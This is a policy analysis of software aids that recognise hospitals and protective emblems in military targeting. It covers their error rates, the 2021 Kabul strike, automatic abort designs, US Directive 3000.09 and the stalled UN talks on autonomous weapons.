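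Accuracy is a poor measure for this job. With the same figures, the aid classifies 949 of the 1,000 targets correctly, or 94.9 percent. A program that never flagged anything would classify 980 correctly, or 98 percent, but would miss every protected object on the list.

If the headquarters moves the threshold, the effect depends on how much the scores of protected and unprotected objects overlap. The table assumes that each group's scores follow a bell curve, that both curves have the same width, and that they are just far enough apart to give the 90 and 5 percent in the example. Real scores will be less regular, but the pattern is typical.

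| Threshold | Protected objects caught, of 20 | Missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 15 | 5 | 12 | 56% |
| As in the example | 18 | 2 | 49 | 27% |
| Lower | 19 | 1 | 98 | 16% |
| Very low | 19.8 | 0.2 | 269 | 7% |

(The bottom row is an average: about one batch of 1,000 targets in five would contain a miss.)

Catching each additional protected object adds more false alarms than the last. Going from 15 to 18 adds about 12 false alarms per extra object caught, going from 18 to 19 adds 49, and the final step adds over 200. Whether a step is worthwhile depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If a false alarm takes ten minutes of an analyst's time and a miss kills the patients in a ward, 49 false alarms are worth accepting. They are much harder to justify if each one delays a strike that troops under fire are waiting for. False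 alarms also do more harm if reviewers who have seen too many begin to dismiss warnings without checking them.

The number of protected objects among the targets matters as much as the threshold. If the same aid checked 1,000 targets in a crowded city and 200 were protected, 82 percent of its flags would be right, but it would miss 20 protected objects rather than 2. If only 2 were protected, fewer than 4 percent of its flags would be right. The share of correct flags that a vendor quotes from a trial therefore depends on the proportion of protected objects in the trial as well as on the aid.

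Combining methods can reduce misses, but it helps less when the methods tend to miss the same objects. Suppose a headquarters uses two checks that each miss 10 percent of protected objects, and flags a target when either finds something. If their misses were independent, together they would miss only 1 percent, and false alarms would roughly double to 96. But the misses probably aren't independent. A clinic that opened last week in a rented house is likely to be missing from the list, to have no emblem on the roof and to have no transmitter, all for the same reason. In the extreme case where both checks fail on the same objects, the second adds false alarms and catches nothing new. A headquarters would gain most from a second check that relies on different evidence, such as recent movement at the door.

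An average catch rate also may not show which objects the aid misses. If 18 of 20 protected objects are large, marked, long-established hospitals and the other two are converted buildings, an aid can catch 90 percent of the objects while missing both converted buildings.

### What is known about accuracy

Published figures for working systems are scarce, and almost all of them concern finding military objects. The most quoted are for Maven. A March 2026 Air Force Times article reports that Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and under 30 percent of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, so they describe older models. Accounts also differ about when the software performs badly. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, names snow, dense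 foliage and decoys, and links the drop in accuracy to desert terrain where weather can change the landscape abruptly.

Earlier versions did worse. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book on Maven, reports that the system's detections were wrong more than half the time during its first deployment, in Somalia. In the same period, an algorithm spotted a person hiding in bushes during a live raid whom every human screener had overlooked. An aid with a low detection threshold can produce mostly false alarms and still find things that people miss.

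The Somalia figure and the 60 percent figure may not measure the same thing. "Wrong more than half the time" describes the share of detections that were mistaken. "Correctly identified 60 percent of objects" could mean that Maven failed to find the other 40 percent, or that it found them but mislabelled them. Neither figure can replace the 90 and 5 percent in the worked example or show how often Maven mistook an ambulance for a military truck.

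No newer accuracy figure for Maven appears to be public, although the system has grown a great deal. In *National Security Space Programs*, NGA's deputy director, Markham (2026), told a House subcommittee in March that the agency's Maven programme produces millions of detections and has over 30,000 active users, and that commands report detecting objects of interest in up to 80 percent less time. The testimony includes no error rate. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that more than 100,000 personnel were using the Maven Smart System by September. Neither speed nor the number of users shows how accurate the system is, and at this scale even a small error rate would produce many mistakes. If 1 percent of labels were wrong, every million detections would include 10,000 mistakes.

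The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) accredits its models against criteria for accuracy and reliability. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* (2025) reported that two models had passed, one of them Maven's. On its web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, the agency says Maven tells objects from non-objects "with high accuracy". That is a much easier task than telling a field hospital from a command post.

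The models have very probably improved since 2024. CSIS reports that the platform's performance has improved dramatically since the army exercises of 2023 and 2024, and Pierson considers the technology mature and blames institutions for its slow adoption. She also explains why accuracy on military objects may not carry over to protected ones. Models need "negative examples", pictures of things that resemble the target but are something else, and she writes that these often matter as much as the positive ones. For a model that looks for armoured vehicles, an ambulance is a negative example. If the training set contains few ambulances, the model has had little chance to learn the difference, even if it has processed many tanks. Secrecy rules often prevent developers from getting the images they need, and labels detailed enough for targeting go out of date as equipment and camouflage change.

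The confidence score can also mislead. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting model was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions while reporting 90 percent confidence, according to Air Force Times. Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. Even a cautious rule for checking targets can fail if the scores are wrong. If a headquarters tells its staff to check every target with more than a 1 percent chance of being protected, and the model reports 0.1 percent when the true figure is 10 percent, the rule will not require them to check that target. Pierson notes that the military has little doctrine on how to handle confidence scores.

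Whether an aid with a known error rate is good enough depends on what it replaces. CSIS quotes an executive at the satellite company Maxar, who said in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's imagery. Without a model, nobody would look at most of those images, so a model that catches even half of the protected objects would be a gain. The same model would make identification worse if it replaced an experienced analyst who would have studied a building for an hour.

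The public can't judge which of these cases is more common. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that introducing Maven made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) says states bear the burden of showing, "in a way that is explainable and verifiable", that their use of such tools complies with the law. A force could start by publishing miss and false-alarm rates for protected objects, along with the test conditions. It could do this without revealing which military equipment its models recognise best.

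### The missing test for protected emblems

Such rates may not exist, because US policy does not require anyone to measure them. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored*, published in April 2026, argues that the Department of Defense does not specifically require targeting algorithms to recognise humanitarian workers and has no clear standard for measuring whether they do. Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews of autonomous weapons, and the department has general principles for responsible AI, but neither amounts to a test of whether an algorithm recognises the red cross emblem.

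The argument is that developers train military models mainly to detect threats, using footage from the wars in Iraq, Afghanistan and Ukraine that shows mostly combat and lawful targets. Protective emblems therefore "appear to be absent" from the training sets, or the models treat them as background. Aid work also resembles military activity from above, because aid workers travel in convoys, sometimes in armoured vehicles, store supplies in guarded compounds, use a lot of radio equipment and talk regularly to armed groups. Many display their organisation's own logo rather than a Geneva Conventions emblem. A model trained only to recognise threats could flag aid workers as targets, and existing tests would not reveal the error.

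The policy gap is the best-supported part of this argument. The claim about training data is an inference, as the word "appear" suggests, because the data sets are secret. The legal conclusion is also somewhat hasty. Just Security argues that the gap falls "patently short" of the American duty to take feasible precautions under Article 57 and the matching customary rules. Only the customary rules bind the United States, and they don't prescribe a method. A force that checks every target against a good no-strike list and has an analyst look at recent imagery may be taking adequate precautions even if its software has never processed a red cross. That defence weakens as a force relies more on the software to identify targets.

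The proposed remedy is a set of pass/fail tests that an algorithm fails if it recommends a strike when a protected emblem is present. Regional commanders would also certify, before deployment, that a system had been validated for the aid organisations and civilian conditions in their area. The ICRC would convene a working group on training data and standards. Congress would require the Pentagon to disclose when an algorithm was involved in harm to civilians, even if the algorithm only supported a human decision.

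A pass/fail test costs less than most weapons testing, but its result is informative only if the test is designed carefully. An aid that misses 14 percent of red cross emblems would still have about a 5 percent chance of recognising all of them in a 20-image test (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05), so a perfect score cannot confidently rule out a miss rate that high. Ruling out a miss rate above 1 percent with the same confidence would take about 300 images without a failure, varied in light, angle, distance and weather. Testers must also count false alarms, since an aid that never recommends a strike would otherwise pass. They would have to repeat the test after every update, which would be harder if the Pentagon bought models it can retrain continuously, as Pierson recommends.

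One objection to aids that recognise protective emblems is that fighters may paint a red cross on an ammunition store, or corrupt the training data to cause an outrage. Just Security accepts the risk but argues, correctly as a matter of law, that an enemy's crime does not cancel the duty to protect civilians. Misuse is also a weaker objection to recognising emblems than to obeying them automatically, because an aid can report a red cross without determining what happens next.

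The more serious limitation is that an emblem test misses protected objects that display no emblem. It would not recognise the Kunduz hospital, which displayed no red cross, or the unmarked clinic in the barracks. Schools and ordinary homes have no emblem under the Geneva Conventions. Just Security calls emblem recognition an achievable first step, which seems a fair assessment.

### Kabul, 2021

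A Just Security article uses two strikes to illustrate what untested algorithms might do. An American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 killed an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, and nine other civilians, seven of them children, after people had loaded water jugs into Ahmadi's car. An Israeli strike in Lebanon in November 2023 killed a grandmother and her three granddaughters, whose family had also been loading water. The article describes a "very real possibility" that algorithms matched both scenes to the pattern of a car bomb, but says it is "impossible to know" how the targets were selected.

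The public record suggests that the error in the Kabul strike was human. U.S. Central Command (2021) gave a detailed account three weeks after the strike. On 26 August, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and many more Afghans at the airport. The strike cell, the team responsible for finding and hitting imminent threats, had since received more than 60 warnings of further attacks, several of which mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. On the morning of the strike, a white Corolla arrived at a compound the team associated with the Islamic State's Afghan branch. Drones followed the car for about eight hours, and when men put containers in the boot that afternoon, the team thought they were explosives.

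The official review, the Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), similarly attributed the deaths to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". It found no violation of the law of war. It concluded that the assessment of the car came mainly from how people interpreted intelligence and the car's movements. The public summary does not mention an algorithm.

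The Inspector General, Lt. Gen. Sami Said, told reporters that the intelligence had probably been sound but had been wrongly tied to that house and car, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*. Once that link was made, innocent events looked sinister. For example, the team had seen someone hand over a computer bag, and the airport bomber had used one.

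According to Kraus, the strike took place "without any assistance from Maven". The full investigation is still classified, so outsiders cannot rule out a role for other software, but no public evidence supports blaming any. The Inspector General's summary uses the term "confirmation bias" for people who had formed a theory about a car and interpreted everything they saw to fit it, whereas Just Security describes confirmation bias as a common problem with AI.

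One member of the Maven team drew the opposite lesson, claiming that the ten civilians would have lived if the Pentagon had put AI on drone feeds sooner. That claim is no better supported. The software of the time made many mistakes, and a correct label of "car" or "person" would not have shown that the car belonged to an aid worker. Searching the places where the car stopped might have helped, because one of them housed an office of the charity Nutrition and Education International, but only if someone had recorded the office.

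An aid would have been most likely to help at the very end. The team reported two adult men at the scene, but analysts who later reviewed the video without time pressure found signs of a child at the compound two minutes before the launch. Software that detects people might have picked up the same signs in time. The car pulled into the compound at 4:51 in the afternoon and the missile hit it at 4:53, so any alert would have had only those two minutes to reach someone who could stop the strike. The support teams operating the drones could pass such information to the strike cell only by secure chat.

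## Deciding what the aid may do when it finds a protected object

An alert in the last two minutes before the Kabul strike would have helped only if someone had read it and called off the missile. Designers can give software more authority by letting it delay an attack until a person responds, or divert the weapon automatically. Whether they should depends on how often the aid is wrong and how well people would have decided with only a warning.

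### From a warning to an abort

At a minimum, an aid can show a warning, such as "possible hospital 40 metres from the aim point", and let the attack go ahead unless someone stops it. A false alarm then wastes a few seconds, so designers can set a low threshold and catch more protected objects. A correct warning also matters legally even if nobody acts on it, because a crew that has read it can't plead ignorance. But a warning may arrive too late, as the email giving the hospital's location did at Kunduz, or a crew that is already sure of its target may read it and carry on.

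The software can also require the operator to give a reason before continuing. This takes perhaps half a minute and leaves a record for investigators. The wording of the question matters a good deal. "Why are you attacking?" prompts the crew to give the reason they already had in mind, which at Kunduz would have been that the compound matched the controller's description. "What shows that this is not the hospital listed at these coordinates?" is much harder to answer without checking. Even so, an operator who sees the same question forty times a day will settle on a stock answer, and software that accepts any text will accept that too.

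Requiring a second approval brings in someone who has not spent the past hour watching the target and forming a theory about it. US forces already do something similar when they let only the combatant commander or a representative change the status of a listed place. A second approval takes time, though, and troops under fire may have to wait for an officer who is busy with another strike. The approver also needs evidence that the operator lacks. The controller who confirmed the target at Kunduz could not see it, so he made the crew more confident without telling them anything new. Two approvers may be less careful than one if each assumes that the other has checked.

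A block prevents a step the attack needs, such as weapon release, until someone lifts it. Unlike a warning, it works even when nobody is paying attention. A block tied to where the gunship was aiming would have delayed the Kunduz attack. However, a block turns every false alarm into a delayed or lost attack. It also enforces outdated entries, so a long-closed school stays blocked even when the enemy is firing from it.

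A block that the operator can lift with one click is little more than an alert. But if nobody can lift it, the designers have taken over decisions that the law leaves to commanders, such as whether a hospital has lost its protection after its occupants ignored a warning.

Of these measures, only an abort after launch can respond to a change in the final moments, such as a family running into the target building while the weapon is in the air. A weapon that flies at 250 metres per second and can recognise an ambulance from two kilometres away has eight seconds before impact. That is too little time for a person to look at a picture and reply, and jamming may have cut the link, so the weapon must act on what its own sensor detects. It must also have somewhere safe to come down. If it diverts into a field where displaced people are camping, the abort has only moved the harm, and if it lands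 without exploding, someone may find it later.

A force can choose different levels for different attacks. When staff have planned an attack for weeks, blocking it until someone reviews the flag may delay it by only a few hours, though the review also takes up reviewers' limited time. When troops are under fire, commanders may accept nothing stronger than a warning. An abort makes the most sense for weapons with long flight times, because more can change before they arrive.

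### A weapon that can refuse an order

In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, Galliott and Scholz (2018) argued for an automatic abort. They call their design "minimally just" because it is meant only to prevent a short list of clear wrongs. Both worked in Australian defence research, and Galliott also co-wrote the proposal to mark protected sites with QR codes.

In this design, people choose the target through the normal process, and the weapon receives the target data from outside. As the weapon approaches, its software checks the area the weapon would affect for protected symbols, protected locations, signs of surrender (including electronic beacons) and people who are out of the fight. If it detects one that the targeting staff did not expect, the weapon abandons the attack and follows a failsafe instruction. What counts as unexpected depends on what the staff knew and recorded beforehand.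 If they knowingly approved an attack on a marked site, the weapon does not abandon the attack because of the marking, and a log records their decision for later review.

Galliott and Scholz concede that these recognition tasks range from easy to difficult. In one of their examples, a missile strikes a Red Cross facility, which a weapon might have avoided by recognising the emblem or checking a stored location. In another, a guided bomb hits a railway bridge just as a passenger train crosses it. A passenger train has no emblem, no fixed location and no way to surrender, so a weapon that looked only for the listed signs would have continued the attack. Such a weapon would also have hit the unmarked clinic in the old barracks.

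The article does not specify what the failsafe instruction should be. In *AI in Weapons*, an earlier conference version, Scholz and Galliott wrote that such a system "will never" take action to harm protected people or infrastructure. That claim is fair for the choice of target, which a person made, but less convincing for the diversion, because the software would choose where the bomb lands instead.

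They contrast their design with the "ethical governor" of Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist. Arkin's governor sits between the part of a robot that proposes attacks and the weapons that carry them out. It checks each proposed attack against the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Its designers must write these as logical statements about what is forbidden, permitted and required. The governor must establish that the resulting behaviour is permissible overall, which includes being proportionate.

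Suppose a mortar team is shelling a village and a man next to the team raises his hands. The minimally-just weapon detects the unexpected surrender and aborts. The governor has to weigh the risk to the man against the advantage of stopping the mortar, given the available weapons and the rules of engagement. Its decision could be better than aborting, or much worse if any part of the calculation is wrong.

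The difference is smaller than the labels "minimal" and "maximal" suggest, because both systems can veto an attack that something else has proposed. The governor's approval is in effect a judgment that the attack is lawful, whereas the minimally-just weapon flies on if it finds nothing on its list. The people who ordered the weapon's attack remain responsible for judging it, so a commander cannot treat a completed flight as proof that the target was lawful.

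Galliott and Scholz hold that forces have a moral duty to build the minimal version, whereas building the maximal one is praiseworthy at best and possibly unethical. They argue that complex moral reasoning gives a machine more chances to make a fatal error, particularly when interests conflict. Operators who rely on it may also lose their own ability to make moral decisions, and be unable to manage if it fails. The one advantage they grant a maximal system is that it could recognise that lethal action is morally required when its engineers had not foreseen the need.

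Part of this case is out of date. Its evidence against more capable AI includes Microsoft's Tay, a chatbot that the company withdrew after it began producing offensive messages, and AI has advanced greatly since then. Better reasoning would help a governor compare harms, but it would not settle how many civilian deaths are excessive for a given military advantage, which human lawyers and commanders also dispute, or whether anyone should hand that judgement to a machine.

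### Whether stopping an attack really needs less judgement

The argument for letting software stop force but not authorise it is partly logical. An attack is lawful only if the target is a military objective, it has no special protection, the expected civilian harm is not excessive, and the attackers have taken feasible precautions. Anyone who authorises the attack has to be right about all four conditions. A system that judged each one correctly 95 percent of the time, with independent errors, would get all four right only about 81 percent of the time (0.95^4). An unlawful attack can be stopped by finding one condition that fails, so software that detects patients in a building doesn't need to estimate the military value of destroying it.

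Stopping an attack whenever the software detects a protected object works well only if the object's presence makes the attack unlawful, and often it doesn't. A hospital may have lost its protection. A strike on a missile launcher may be proportionate even if it endangers an ambulance parked 60 metres away. A rule such as "stop if there is a red cross" is simple because it ignores these cases. The minimally-just design handles them by leaving expected objects to the targeting staff, who must still make the difficult judgement, but at an earlier stage.

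The argument also holds only if not attacking is safe. For a planned strike on an empty depot, it usually is. In the mortar example, aborting the strike spares the man with his hands up but lets the shelling of the village continue. A wrong stop can also lead to deaths among the attacker's own troops or the civilians they are trying to protect. The crew may also try again with a larger or less accurate weapon that has no such software.

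The earlier example of 1,000 targets gives a rough idea of the trade-off. The aid raised 67 flags, of which 18 were right and 49 were false. If every flag stops an attack, the force spares 18 protected objects and loses 49 attacks. A warning alone might have stopped some of the same attacks, so the added effect of a block depends on how people would have responded to a warning. The table compares two imaginary headquarters.

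| How staff respond to warnings | Protected objects spared by warnings | Attacks wrongly stopped by warnings | Further objects spared by a block | Further attacks wrongly stopped by a block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They heed 80% of correct warnings and 20% of false ones | 14 | 10 | 4 | 39 |
| They heed 10% of all warnings | 2 | 5 | 16 | 44 |

A block wrongly stops about 11 attacks for every additional protected object it spares at the careful headquarters, and fewer than 3 at the careless one. If each mistaken strike on a protected object would kill ten people, the block saves lives overall only when a wrong stop leads to fewer than about 0.9 deaths on average at the careful headquarters, or fewer than about 3.7 at the careless one.

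These figures are invented, and they count every life equally, which commanders might not do. But they suggest that machine authority is most useful where people respond badly to warnings, and that it can do harm where people respond well and delay is dangerous. Stopping does need less judgement in each case, but someone still has to judge in advance which operations could tolerate a wrong stop, and limit the block or the abort to those.

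### Objections to automatic stops

Fake emblems, such as a red cross painted on an ammunition store, matter more once a weapon automatically holds fire when it detects one. Galliott and Scholz reply that faking an emblem is perfidy, which Additional Protocol I prohibits, and that staff could expose the fraud by checking suspicious sites with the Red Cross. Strictly, perfidy means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by abusing his trust, but the treaty separately bans any improper use of the emblem, so painting the store is unlawful even if it isn't perfidy. Galliott and Scholz add that the weapon reacts only to unexpected emblems.

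That last reply helps, though not immediately. A freshly painted emblem is unexpected, so the first weapon will abort. The staff can then investigate, decide that the emblem is false and approve a second attack. The fraud only delays an attack on a warehouse, but a rocket launcher on a truck may have moved away by then.

A subtler worry is that someone could alter an image so that a machine classifies it differently from a person. Galliott and Scholz describe an experiment in which researchers put marks resembling wear and tear on stop signs, and a neural network classified every one as a 45-mph speed sign. A second team ran the altered signs through software that first locates a sign in the scene and then classifies it, and it recognised them every time. Galliott and Scholz find this somewhat reassuring but call for more research. The support is weak, because the result shows only that one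 attack failed against one kind of software, on traffic signs. Still, if someone did hide a real emblem from the weapon, the attack would go ahead as it would have without the feature. A false emblem that only the machine can detect would be worse, because the staff would see the weapon abort for no visible reason.

Their answer to enemies who attack the weapon's sensor is weaker. They reason that a humanitarian site would not attack the sensor, so the safeguard is no longer needed if the target does. But the jamming may come from an air-defence unit that has nothing to do with the people in the target area, so it doesn't show whether there is a clinic nearby.

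The wrong stops in the table are real losses, and commanders may object that weapons that sometimes withhold a strike will lose battles. The Department of Defense's own standard for minimising failures also requires a force to keep achieving its mission. But stopping a strike on a hospital loses no legitimate military effect, because the force had no right to make that strike. It may even bring a military gain, since incidents involving civilians or allied troops could lead host countries to restrict American bases and flights, as Senator Ruben Gallego has pointed out.

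If operators can switch off a safeguard, it will probably be off when it is most needed, because several false alarms will have led someone to disable it. If designers make it permanent, nobody can turn it off when it malfunctions. The Department of Defense requires both protection against tampering and clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate a weapon's functions. A force can meet both requirements by controlling who may use the switch. It could require the same level of authority to disable a protected-object check as to remove a hospital from the no-strike list, and log every use of the switch. These controls would keep a tired operator from disabling the check, but they would not stop a commander who has decided to do without it.

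The last objection, a political one, is that governments may accept autonomous weapons they would otherwise have refused if a company can advertise that its weapon recognises the red cross, even though the same weapon can't tell a farmer from a fighter. Galliott and Scholz give some grounds for suspicion, since they wrote partly to argue against the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and warned that banning AI in weapons might prevent life-saving features.

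The two issues are separable, however. Their abort works on targets that people have chosen, so engineers could put it in an ordinary guided bomb. The definition in the UN's draft text on autonomous weapons, discussed below, covers systems that identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks, so it doesn't cover a bomb that can only break off an attack on a target a person selected. A state could therefore support both a ban on autonomous weapons and the abort feature. Using the feature to argue for autonomy is a mistake only when someone treats a weapon's success in a test of recognizing emblems as evidence that it can choose its own targets.

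### What American policy requires

US policy doesn't prescribe how much authority a protected-object check should have. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve every engagement. Someone may exercise judgement by choosing the area, the time and the type of target, and then leave the weapon to find the target.

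The closest thing to an abort rule requires a weapon to complete its engagement within a time, an area and other limits consistent with what the commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing.

Suppose a drone is sent to destroy a rocket launcher inside a marked area before noon. If it has found nothing by noon, it must stop or seek human input. If it finds the launcher at 11:50 with a school bus parked alongside, it is still within its time and area, so the bus would trigger the same rule only if someone had made the absence of civilians one of the "other relevant environmental and operational constraints". The directive allows a force to add that constraint, which would give a protected-object check a clear basis in policy, but does not require it.

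Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. Before development, the officials verify, among other things, that the design and planned use account for risks to things that are not targets. Before fielding, they also verify that operators will understand which actions the weapon performs and which they must perform themselves. After later software changes, testers must confirm that critical safety features still work.

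The senior review has large exceptions. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need it, and neither do some supervised defensive systems, such as those that intercept incoming missiles to protect a crewed ship. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive it in cases of urgent military need. A guided bomb aimed at the clinic in the old barracks would be semi-autonomous at most, so the senior reviewers would probably never have considered whether it should recognise patients.

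The directive is now under revision. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it. Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* that the order was part of a wider push for the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster. According to a 12 June letter from Senator Gallego's office (2026) to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the memorandum's stated aims include "eliminat[ing] unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and adapting commercial or open-source AI.

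Gallego objected that 90 days might not be enough to analyse how the changes would affect the risks of friendly fire and civilian harm. Gallego also worried that an enemy might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident, to turn a host country against the American presence. In the letter, the senator asked Hegseth six questions, with answers due by 26 June. One was how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by the recommendations of decision-support software, as well as by weapons. Another was whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which works on these systems, had staff dedicated to civilian harm.

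Gallego was responding to the memorandum's aims because there was no public draft. The Pentagon could speed up review without weakening it, for example by removing duplicate paperwork while keeping the requirement to stop or ask. Shorter testing is a more serious concern for protected objects, because rare recognition failures show up only over many trials.

The 90 days ended on 3 September. The government had still not published a new version by late September, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that relayed a Washington Post article. No published revision had come to light by early December. The Pentagon may have finished a text without releasing it, but the 2023 version is the latest that outsiders can read, so they cannot tell whether the rule on ending engagements has survived.

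### Human control in international law and at the UN

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that have joined the treaty to determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The official commentary of 1987 extends this duty to modified weapons, so adding an abort feature would itself require a legal review, as Galliott and Scholz note. They would like these reviews to treat the ability to recognise and spare protected objects as a recommended standard, and they want states to share images and code openly so that poorer countries can afford the feature and researchers can find its faults. However, Article 36 does not prescribe a review method, and each state reviews its own weapons.

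Article 36, a British organisation named after the article, campaigns for a treaty requiring meaningful human control over autonomous weapons. The ICRC also wants binding rules. According to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), the ICRC and the United Nations have called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict and on those that target people.

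Under the proposed ban on weapons that target people, machines would not have to recognise when someone is surrendering, which is one of the hardest tasks in this field. The ban would not prevent mistakes about buildings, because a weapon designed to destroy military equipment could still hit a clinic next to a parked truck. Reducing that risk depends more on the ban on unpredictable weapons and on limits to where and how long a weapon may search.

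States have discussed such rules for over ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. The group's December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and for limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements. Under the draft, states should also ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can deactivate or destroy itself, and that it cannot significantly change its own mission without human intervention.

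The deactivation clause comes closest to the abort after launch. It provides a way to stop the weapon but doesn't specify what should cause it to stop, so a weapon could comply even if it couldn't recognise a hospital.

The experts weakened the text at their final session, which began on 31 August 2026. Their chair removed a paragraph that covered manufacture, among other matters, because some delegations found "shall" too much like treaty language and "should" risked diluting existing duties. Switzerland called the revised draft a possible "landing zone" but warned against diluting it further, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but were prepared to work with the text.

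More deletions followed on the last day, when the United States and Russia forced out a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which also relayed the Washington Post's reporting. Xinhua's account adds that the two countries had language on predictable and reliable operation and on ethical considerations removed. This happened in a closed meeting to which each brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice the number of diplomats in other delegations.

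Of the deleted provisions, the requirement for human review is the most relevant to protected objects. It would have required a person to look at a target before the strike, when a warning, a request for reasons or a second approval can still have an effect. The Post also noted that several of the deleted provisions resemble parts of Directive 3000.09. The deletions might indicate what the Pentagon intends to change in its revision, but they are weak evidence because governments often oppose international rules that they are willing to impose on themselves.

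The group adopted its report in the early hours of 5 September. Human Rights Watch called the result "significantly watered down" in *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), but noted that a record number of states now supported negotiations on binding rules. Governments interpret even the remaining language on control differently. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record that this language creates no legal standard beyond existing law and does not require constant direct human control.

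The CCW's review conference met in Geneva in November to decide what would follow. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a detailed account sympathetic to a treaty, reports that a majority initially backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. The conference works by consensus, so supporters kept making concessions. By about two in the morning on 21 November, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly rejected both the word "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

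The states therefore agreed that the experts would develop an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that there was no treaty mandate because major military powers, including the United States and Russia, opposed it. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, defended the compromise as a "significant step forward".

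The ICRC (2026) regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate for negotiations. Three days after the conference ended, the ICRC's president, Spoljaric, took the matter to the UN Security Council, arguing in *ICRC president* (2026) that no weapon or technology should put the conduct of hostilities "beyond the limits of human control". The experts could still restore the requirement for people to review AI-selected targets, but they must agree on the instrument by consensus, so a single state can block it.

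## Telling a mistake from a decision: the operator-intent problem

The deleted UN provision would have required a person to review every target that AI selects. Even with that review, an aid can establish beyond doubt that a building is a hospital without showing the reviewer whether the operator is attacking it by mistake, lawfully, or unlawfully on purpose. Better recognition does not solve this operator-intent problem, because the missing facts are about the attacker.

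### One hospital, four operators

Suppose a hospital is on the no-strike list and has a red crescent on its roof, and an automated aid always recognises it. In each of four versions of this scenario, a different operator aims a weapon at the hospital.

Adams thinks the hospital is a barracks because the target folder describes a barracks. Brook knows it is a hospital, but enemy fighters have been firing mortars from its courtyard and ignored a 24-hour warning to stop. The combatant commander has approved a strike after weighing the likely harm to patients. Clarke has the same signed approval, but the fighters left last night. Dunn knows that the hospital is treating patients and has done nothing to lose its protection, and wants to destroy it anyway.

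The aid reports the same match each time, but the right response differs.

| Operator | What the aid should do | Information it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Adams, who is mistaken | Hold the attack and show the evidence that the building is a hospital | What Adams believes the building is |
| Brook, who has a lawful approval | Let the attack go ahead, but keep checking for anything the approver did not consider | That someone with authority approved an attack on this building as a hospital, and on what terms |
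| Clarke, whose approval is out of date | Hold the attack and send the new facts to the approver | Which facts the approval depended on, and that one has changed |
| Dunn, who intends a crime | Withhold clearance, alert someone outside Dunn's control and keep a record | That no valid approval exists, or that the one on file is false |

A camera might show that the mortar has gone, but almost nothing else in the right-hand column. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023), which proposes emblems that machines can detect, suggests a drone could respond to one by asking the operator for confirmation or by refusing to fire. A request for confirmation may well stop Adams, who learns something new from it. Brook and Dunn will confirm, and so will Clarke, who doesn't know that the fighters have gone. A refusal would block all four strikes, and it would take the decision about Brook's away from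 the commander.

The proposal also raises the possibility of issuing and revoking emblems individually, so a revoked emblem could signal that a hospital had lost its protection. If the attacking force could revoke emblems, Dunn's superiors might do so dishonestly. If only a neutral body could, Brook might have to wait for its decision while the mortars kept firing.

Dunn can also lie, claiming to see a barracks to look like Adams or forging an approval to look like Brook. A convincing warning helps a little in telling Dunn from Adams, because Adams will stop and Dunn won't. But Brook won't stop either, so the aid still needs a record of the approval that Dunn could not have written alone.

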